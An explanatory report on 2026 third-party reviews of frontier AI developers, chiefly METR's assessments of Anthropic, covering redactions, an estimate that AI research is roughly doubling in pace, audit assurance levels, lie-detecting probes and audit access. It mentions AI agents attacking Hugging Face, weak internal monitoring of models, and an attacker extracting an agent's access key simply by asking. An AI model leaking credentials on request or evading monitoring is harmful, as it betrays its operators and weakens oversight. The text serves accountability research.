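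The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the draft they received a week before the planned publication date as a notice, not a request for permission. They could comment on the draft, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and to add information. METR therefore had more editorial independence than in its reviews of Anthropic's reports, where Anthropic could veto publication.

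But companies could also avoid bad publicity by leaving the pilot. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave without METR revealing that it had taken part. If a company had left after seeing a damaging private report, the public report would have covered only the others. Readers can't tell whether this happened. A veto over a review METR has already announced is easier to notice, because people can see that the review is missing.

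Each company could also redact or anonymize its own confidential information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. It said the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the report did not mark these removals. The public got METR's judgment of which redactions mattered, but no full account of how much was removed or why. In the March review, anyone could count the five redactions and see the reason for each.

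METR openly acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

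Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is good practice. The high bar for challenging redactions is more troubling, because companies chose the redactions and METR was the only outsider that could object to them. A reviewer that needs a company's consent for its next assessment also has a reason to be accommodating, even if the company never threatens to refuse. METR stood by its conclusions, but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments should have clearer disclosure standards.

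### The October 2026 review

The last of the four reviews of Anthropic's reports was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered a section of the August 2026 report. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all its conclusions.

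Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were strong. This argument weakens as models become more capable, so it may not hold at the next update. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

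The internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contained examples, withheld from the public, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version has a long appendix on this monitoring, including a part on its limitations. Without those examples, even a careful reader of the appendix could still have come away with too favorable a view.

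In March, much of the private evidence had reassured METR, and a reader without it would have been too worried about some points. In October, the withheld examples made METR more concerned. A reader who sees only that a passage is missing can't tell whether its contents are reassuring or worrying. Anthropic may have had a good security reason to withhold the examples, but METR could publish how they affected its assessment, which was what readers most needed to know, without publishing the examples themselves.

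Anthropic announced better access for METR five days before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. A METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" to the company, but the October reviewers had started work under the earlier terms and did not have it. Better access for METR also did not automatically let the public see more. METR disclosed in the assessment that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

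## The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, with most key evidence redacted

On 5 November 2026, METR published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving and a review of Anthropic's public statements on the subject from August. METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. It had deeper access to the company than in its earlier reviews, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

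The pace matters because a company whose AI speeds up its own research could reach dangerous capabilities before its safety staff or regulators are ready. In its May review, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before it replaced researchers.

### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the effort equaled about two and a half people working full-time. METR held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI. Anthropic also gave METR a private version of its August risk report, its analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

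Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could ask researchers what a test score meant but did not run the tests on those models itself. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected.

One useful fact was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Outsiders normally date a model from its release, but staff may spend months using a model that is never released. A timeline of public launches can therefore miss the models that speed up research the most.

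METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report. However, Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

Six METR staff received the "employee-like access" that Anthropic announced on 15 October, nine weeks into the assessment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. They can use nearly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

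### Who controls the text

METR published a statement on its approach to risk assessment a day before Anthropic's announcement. Under the terms in that statement, as METR applied them in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, emphasized that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

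These terms were better for readers than those of a few months earlier. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's March and May reviews. In September, METR assessed the research abilities of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, partly from the company's scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). METR (2026) drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final wording. Readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

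Under the November terms, Anthropic could not change METR's "about twice as fast" to "somewhat faster," but it could remove the data behind that figure. The line between conclusions and data is not sharp, since the conclusion that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast also reveals something about the company's internal progress. METR wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, so this ambiguity did not cause it a problem in November.

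### How METR estimated the pace

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

The estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes almost two years of its earlier progress in one year. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

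A ratio like this is sensitive to the earlier rate. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier scores understated progress and the true earlier rate was 13.5 points, the ratio would be only 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

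The scores of unreleased models also affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that these scores make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace, as a reader could argue from released models alone. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic let METR publish the scores, so the redactions did not cover everything the company had kept private.

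Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. Progress on open-ended work, such as deciding which research question to pursue, may be slower.

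METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. Even an accurate answer would not mean that models improved 12 times as fast. If staff work took half the time to improve a model and training runs took the other half, making the staff work 12 times as fast would make the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast.

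### What METR could and could not show

METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

The redactions affected METR's main questions to different degrees.

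| Question | What METR published | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The AECI estimate, its uncertainty and the results under other assumptions | Some of the other evidence for the overall judgment |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | An estimate of about 80%, comments from interviews and the staff polls | Some of the evidence METR used to compare AI with other causes |
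| Will anything stop the acceleration? | The conclusion that METR had found no clear bottleneck | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

The first row is the easiest for readers to evaluate. They can dispute the choice of models, question the earlier baseline and see how much the answer changes. They can evaluate little of the third row, on bottlenecks, although it matters most for the future. A bottleneck is anything that limits progress even when other work gets faster, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. If Anthropic's models are about to run into one, the doubling may be temporary. METR found no such bottleneck, but readers don't know which ones it considered or how it ruled them out.

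The final range of 1.3 to 3 is about as wide as the range from the benchmark analysis. The redacted evidence therefore doesn't seem to have settled how fast Anthropic is moving, and may have mattered more for questions about causes and bottlenecks. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another careful reader might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

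### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had addressed the same subject in August, in the public version of its risk report. It wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code that went into its main products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It also reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

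The factor of 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. A LessWrong forum summary of the August report, in *AI hallucinating misleading information*, quotes it as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress." The threshold is an early warning, so crossing it does not mean a catastrophe is likely. But a reader would naturally take "not yet" to mean the company had measured the speedup and knew it was below the threshold.

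The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private report's figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as roughly 2 than as less than 2.

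The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. If the best estimate had been 1.3, with a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would have been about 1%. With a best estimate of 1.8 and the same standard error, the chance would have been about 25%. Anthropic could have written "not yet by a factor of 2" in either case, although a 25% chance of having crossed a warning threshold calls for a different response than a 1% chance.

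Readers could also have been confused about what was doubling. Anthropic's public statement was about how much AI was speeding up its research, while METR's main estimate compares the overall pace of progress with the past. If the overall pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then have multiplied that by about 1.7, which is less than a doubling.

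In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the companion to the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A reader of the public August text would have judged the danger about right but misjudged how close the models were to the threshold.

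Later public documents gave readers slightly more information. According to Mowshowitz, the late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more, which is also consistent with a figure well above 2. Some specialists had expected much less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks people who were surprised by METR's result had paid too little attention to what the companies were already saying.

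### Would the details help other developers?

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, publicly defended them. He acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster.

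Competitors could use some of the evidence, which is a strong reason to withhold it. METR saw data on how Anthropic divides its computing power and how its training methods perform. If a competitor learned from this data that most of the gains came from automating one kind of experiment, it could move its own staff and computers to that work the same week, and Anthropic could not undo the disclosure. This might also harm more than Anthropic's business, because faster progress elsewhere would leave everyone less time to make the technology safe. In September, while METR was working at Anthropic, Dario Amodei had called on the industry to slow down.

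The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much each interest contributed to the redactions. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. The redaction rules in California's law do not cover an evaluator's report, so the law would not have required a fuller explanation.

The reason is much weaker for results than for methods. A competitor can't copy anything from the figure 1.97, or from the statement that Anthropic might have passed a factor of 2. These facts might persuade a competitor that using AI for research is worthwhile, but Anthropic had already said publicly that its research was significantly faster. The private wording came out in November anyway, when Anthropic could still remove non-public information from METR's publications, so by then the company apparently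 no longer thought the wording needed protection.

### Cotra's case for showing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, made the opposing argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), six weeks before the assessment appeared. She thinks discussions of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies are premature because the companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. In her view, the public first needs much more concrete evidence about the risks and how companies are managing them.

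Outside evaluators should therefore publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could judge difficult scientific questions for themselves.

Cotra expects several benefits from this. Companies could learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving quickly, could help set safety standards. The public could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether its investigation was thorough, and a company could choose an evaluator that is too friendly.

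The first of these benefits conflicts directly with Anthropic's reason for redacting, because competitors would learn from what METR publishes. The conflict is smaller for safety methods. Cotra's examples are alignment training and monitoring AI systems, and everyone gains if a second company copies a better monitor. The November evidence was mostly about how Anthropic makes its models more capable. Publishing it would help competitors do the same, so Cotra's first argument is weak in this case.

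Her argument about judging evaluators is stronger here. METR had repeated a counting error from Anthropic's staff survey in March and corrected it only in May, so even a capable evaluator with confidential access can make mistakes. In November its team was not unanimous, and the evidence allowed several interpretations. Readers therefore had more reason than usual to check METR's reasoning, but the redactions made them less able to do so.

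A July estimate by METR researcher Thomas Kwa is a useful contrast because it used public information. Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that AI coding tools had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. This is yet another measure, since model improvement does not necessarily speed up by the same factor as researchers' output. Kwa assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and that code had not become wordier, and noted that some METR colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. A reader who thinks that AI writes code at twice the necessary length can halve the eightfold figure and recalculate, but outside readers cannot adjust the redacted bottleneck analysis in this way.

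Cotra accepts some redactions to protect intellectual property. She says that METR left its own prompts and code out of its report on the Hugging Face attack, but she thinks a careful reader of that report could still interpret the evidence about as well as she could. In November, by contrast, METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report. He also supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could let Congress see the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors. The public would then have to rely on Congress's judgment as well as METR's, unless Congress published what it found.

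### What a notice of redaction can do

METR's notice lets readers know that most of METR's best evidence came from outside the published benchmark analysis. Without the notice, readers would probably assume that this analysis was the main basis for METR's conclusions, and someone who disputed it might think they had refuted the whole assessment.

Such notices are also useful because they differ between METR's reports. In its report earlier in the year on four companies' internal use of AI, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where noted otherwise. Readers who compare the two notices can see that the November conclusions depend much more on redacted evidence.

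But readers who are told that something important is missing still don't know what it would have changed. In the refusal example, one reviewer might consider the 100 harmful answers too vague to matter, while another might find some of them usable. If the first reviewer wrote only that the conclusion depended on the redacted answers, readers would not know that another reviewer might dispute that conclusion.

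METR went beyond a bare notice by disclosing that its evidence was ambiguous and its team divided, which can help readers avoid placing too much confidence in the estimate. Even with these disclosures, readers can't repeat the redacted analysis, find errors in it, or offer an interpretation that METR overlooked. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said of METR's new access that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes.

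A notice in the August report could have been much more informative without revealing any training secrets. It could have included the sentence "Our central estimate is just below 2, and we may already have passed it." When the important fact is a company's own uncertainty, the company can usually state it directly and redact only the supporting data.

### Anthropic's statement about its threshold

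After the assessment appeared, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already, judging by METR's report and the company's policy. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

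The policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic could announce that it had met the threshold without agreeing with METR that its July models might have crossed it. During its eleven weeks of access, METR had seen Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, but investors and the public had little way to check the expectations the company gave as its grounds.

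## Who qualifies as a reviewer and how confidential material is protected

Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer, agreed the terms with it and decided which confidential evidence METR could publish. OpenAI had similar control over the only outside investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which METR also carried out. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms. Three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices and worked on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

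No public body seems to accredit reviewers of frontier developers yet. The EU has procedures for vetting researchers who study online platforms and for appointing experts to help the AI Office, but neither creates a pool of approved auditors that a developer must choose from. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would set audit requirements for frontier companies.

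In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommended an accreditation program with several tiers and specialties. It also proposed an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. This nonprofit would have government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Ten months later, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, was still calling for minimum qualifications. Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI audits. Accreditation therefore exists for some AI audits, but it does not determine who may examine a frontier developer's unreleased models.

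Evaluators have meanwhile written their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets five conditions. Evaluators should not be owned or governed by a frontier company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. A consulting firm that also resold the developer's models would probably not meet this condition. Companies should use several evaluators and let them disclose their disagreements. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and companies should have only a limited time to request redactions. Evaluators should also be protected from retaliation and get the same access as a company's own senior risk staff.

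The letter points to a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which METR and SecureBio were among the first to adopt. METR used it early on in the four-company pilot, whose public report did not mark every redaction. A reviewer can therefore follow a voluntary standard and still give readers an incomplete account.

### What an audit can establish at each level

Reviewers can call their work an audit whether they spent a week reading a company's report or months examining its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear.

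| Level | Evidence the auditor relies on | What the conclusion covers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company supplies | Mainly one system | Best current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer unchecked statements by the company | Risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
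| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The same full range | Not yet feasible |

Access should grow with the level and scope of the audit. It can include the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, management records and interviews with staff. By this description, METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic seems closest to AAL-1, because it used only the internal version of a report. The November assessment, which used interviews and internal data, was closer to AAL-2, but neither could have ruled out deliberate deception.

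The proposal covers more kinds of harm than California's law. Auditors would examine misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. They would look at the whole company, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

The paper also proposes attaching conditions to every conclusion and withdrawing it automatically when one of them stops being true. In the refusal example, an auditor might certify the 98% refusal rate on condition that the system prompt and filter stayed the same. The certificate would lapse when the developer loosened the filter, even if the developer considered the change too small to announce. This would require automated monitoring so that the auditor didn't depend on the developer to report the change. The paper would combine this monitoring with periodic deep reviews and extra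 reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Auditors should choose their own measures and criteria. Companies should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. The public might get a summary or a redacted version.

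A company can mislead even an independent auditor without lying, by choosing what the auditor sees (selective disclosure). One defense is to let the auditor pick the records. Suppose 1% of a company's logs show its monitoring system failing. If the company selects 300 logs, they may contain no failures. If the auditor draws 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is about 95%. This works only if the auditor draws from a complete list of the logs.

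Auditors can also compare what a company publishes with what it writes internally, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. Employees can reveal records an auditor didn't know to ask for, but they need legal protection. California's protections might not cover an employee who warned a private auditor instead of a public authority.

### How much access different audits need

Auditors usually ask for as much access as they can get. Goyal and colleagues tested how much that access helps by simulating audits in which a small neural network, called a probe, served as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it could use, and how large it was, with size standing for computing power.

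At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. The next level added the model's numerical confidence in that output. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the calculations between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output.

The study tested the probe on three tasks. The first was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. The second, which used 1,500 small models, was to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The third was to detect lies by four language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion weights.

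For the second and third tasks, the score is the chance that the probe ranks a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with the larger probes |
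| Detect substituted answers | Average score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, but not if the probe sees only final outputs |
| Detect lies | First hidden layer adds 0.13 on average; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |

Data matters most for the first task because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If a hiring tool accepts about half of all applicants, a test with 50 applicants from each group has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, the error falls to about one point. Looking inside the tool does little to reduce this error.

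In the second task, outputs alone were useless no matter how many queries the probe had, because the simulated developer had picked plausible-looking substitute answers. Access to even the layer nearest the input helped, perhaps because that layer held traces of the real input that later layers had lost.

For detecting lies, access to one hidden layer made up for having much less data. A probe with that access and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. A probe with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

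These results suggest that a reviewer can do some jobs well without full access. A refusal rate is also an average of outputs, so an auditor checking the fall from 98% to 95% would probably learn more from thousands of extra requests than from the model's weights. Checking that the developer tested the same configuration it gives to customers is closer to the second task, and a reviewer who sees only outputs could be fooled. A developer that refuses to share its whole model might agree to share one hidden layer, and an auditor trying to detect lies would lose little by seeing only that layer.

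Full access doesn't guarantee a good audit either. With full access and the most data, probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds, and an auditor might not know in advance which kind to look for. For one kind of lie, access to the hidden layers made the results worse.

The study doesn't establish how much access auditors of frontier models need. Two of its tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, and better methods might learn more from the same access. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to documents, logs or staff. In METR's reviews of Anthropic, the company's private answers changed more of METR's objections than the redacted passages did, so a rule that specified only model access could leave out some of the most useful evidence.

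### How METR keeps secrets, and two near misses

A reviewer with deep access holds information that competitors and criminals would want. METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, ranging from public to single-project, and puts the level in the name of each document and chat channel. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda." Only the researchers on that evaluation may run the model or see its answers, and they work in a separate, secret copy of METR's analysis code.

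Many of the rules concern conversation, and METR staff practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them not to put secrets in calendar entries, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms, or bet on prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. Staff should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a colleague's refusal to answer the same question about another model would then suggest that METR has access to that one.

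METR had two security incidents in 2026 that it considered near misses. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either.

In March, a METR researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server was supposed to require a login, but a flaw in its AI-written software turned the login off without warning. An attacker found the server and got an agent's access key to public AI models just by asking the agent for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing credits. METR was slow to notice because its normal work also involves heavy use and frequent error messages, and because it wasn't paying for the credits. The key worked only for public models, so METR's internal separation kept the attacker from reaching sensitive material.

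The second incident came closer to exposing developers' secrets. In May, attackers who appeared to want access to frontier models were probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff into giving up passwords. At the same time, METR's public website for viewing test transcripts had a bug that could have let outsiders read unpublished data. The site's database was meant to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but someone had included some sensitive records by mistake. METR took the vulnerable part of the site offline when it learned of the attackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher eventually found. The attackers had briefly probed that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug.

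Confidentiality levels don't protect a record that is stored in the wrong place. METR has since moved its public services to a separate environment, hired a head of security and added alerts for unusual use of access keys. It published an account of both incidents, but first showed the text to several AI companies and made minor wording changes. An accreditation program could require all reviewers to report such incidents, which would help developers decide whom to trust.

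### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

Researchers are developing audits that keep confidential material inside the company, so reviewers never receive it and can't leak it. For example, *Trustless audits without revealing data or models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), cited by Goyal and colleagues, combines two cryptographic tools. The first, a commitment, is a short code computed from a file. It doesn't reveal the file, but it no longer matches if the company later substitutes a different one. The second, a zero-knowledge proof, lets the company show that it performed a calculation correctly on the committed file without revealing the file.

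In the refusal example, such an audit could work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the new weights, system prompt and filter.
2. The auditor then chooses 2,000 harmful requests. The developer can't adjust its safeguards to suit them, because the changed version would not match the commitment.
3. The developer runs the requests, applies a grading program that both sides have agreed on, and counts 1,900 refusals. It sends the auditor this number and a proof that the committed configuration and the agreed grader produced it.
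4. The auditor's computer checks the proof. The auditor now knows that the measured refusal rate is 95%, but has not seen the weights, the filter or any of the answers.

The proof shows that the calculation was done correctly, but not that the grader identifies refusals correctly. If the grader counts an answer as a refusal because it opens with an apology, the proof will be valid but the refusal rate will be wrong, so somebody still has to read a sample of the answers. The proof also doesn't show that customers get the committed configuration. To show that, the developer would have to supply proofs for answers it gives to ordinary users.

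The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated their method on image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which are much smaller than the models behind chatbots. Special chips that certify which software they ran are an alternative that takes less computation, but the auditor must trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found security flaws in such chips.

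As another option, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having an AI system read material that is too sensitive to share and give the auditor a summary or an analysis. This could work on internal memos, which a mathematical proof can't interpret. But an auditor who hasn't seen the memos can't tell whether the summary left out something important. For the most sensitive material, the paper also suggests the older method of having a few members of the audit team read it at the company's offices under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

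Cryptographic commitments are already practical for preserving evidence. A developer could publish a commitment to its complete test records on the day it released an update, which would take minutes and reveal nothing about the records. If a regulator obtained the records two years later, it could check that nobody had altered them since the update, but it could not check that the developer had included every record.

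### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord is less than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies promised internal controls on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and promised to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would review the findings.

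The accord is voluntary and originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

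The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before they must settle the standards the auditors will test. An auditor could use this time to argue for stricter standards, but a company could also sign a contract with a narrow scope in December and write standards to match it in January.

Desai points out that the accord does not define who may serve as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could apparently be hired to assess them. The main news accounts of the accord also mention no minimum level of access and no duty to publish the findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe reports that go to the board committee. A company could meet this commitment with the public learning at most the auditor's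 name.

The government has not published a standard that auditors could use instead. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release. Only selected companies would know the details.

AFP reported that the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish companies that broke the accord, but added that voluntary codes can't simply be ignored when pressure for regulation is growing. The accord allows for its commitments to become law. If Congress or a regulator takes that step, the contracts that companies sign this winter could become the model, which is a reason to publish their terms now.

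### Cost, capture and secrets between rivals

Desai warns that audits could become too expensive for small developers and suggests matching the requirements to the risk, even though Schellman would profit from wider auditing. For the largest companies, the cost looks modest. METR's November assessment took roughly half a person-year. Even at $1 million per person-year, that would cost about $500,000, or 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue at which California considers a frontier developer large. The company's staff would also have to spend time on the audit, and an AAL-2 audit of a whole company would cost more. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-2 only for the leading developers.

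Capture is harder to prevent. Refusing payment, as METR does, doesn't fully remove an auditor's dependence on the company. The stolen credits had been a gift from a model developer, which shows how valuable free access can be. Paying auditors through an independent fund would help, as would requiring companies to explain why they drop an auditor. An accrediting body could enforce such rules, but it might be captured too, since many people with the right expertise have worked for or with the companies.

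Accreditation might also shut out critics who would never win a company's approval. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators who see a lot with a larger group of outsiders who see less but are more independent. Their results suggest outsiders could do good work on questions about a model's outputs if someone paid for enough queries and computing power. The AI Evaluator Forum likewise wants embedded evaluation to add to broader access for independent researchers, not replace it.

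Companies also worry that auditors will carry secrets from one rival to another. METR examined four competing developers during the same month in 2026, and a researcher who learns how one company trains its models still knows it when examining the next. Codenames and separate teams limit how many people know each secret. Waiting periods before an auditor may join a competitor would also help. Financial auditors often work for competing companies and face the same problem, and *Frontier AI Auditing* cites them as evidence that companies can share sensitive information under controlled terms.

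Strict separation prevents reviewers from comparing companies, which is one of the most useful things a shared reviewer can do. A reviewer who had seen two companies' monitoring systems could tell the company with the weaker system that a better method exists. METR bars its staff from making sweeping comparisons between developers based on non-public information, except in official communication. This protects the developers, but the public hears such comparisons only if METR publishes them. Separation also requires enough qualified people to staff several teams, and the six companies in the accord are all due to hire auditors by the end of December.
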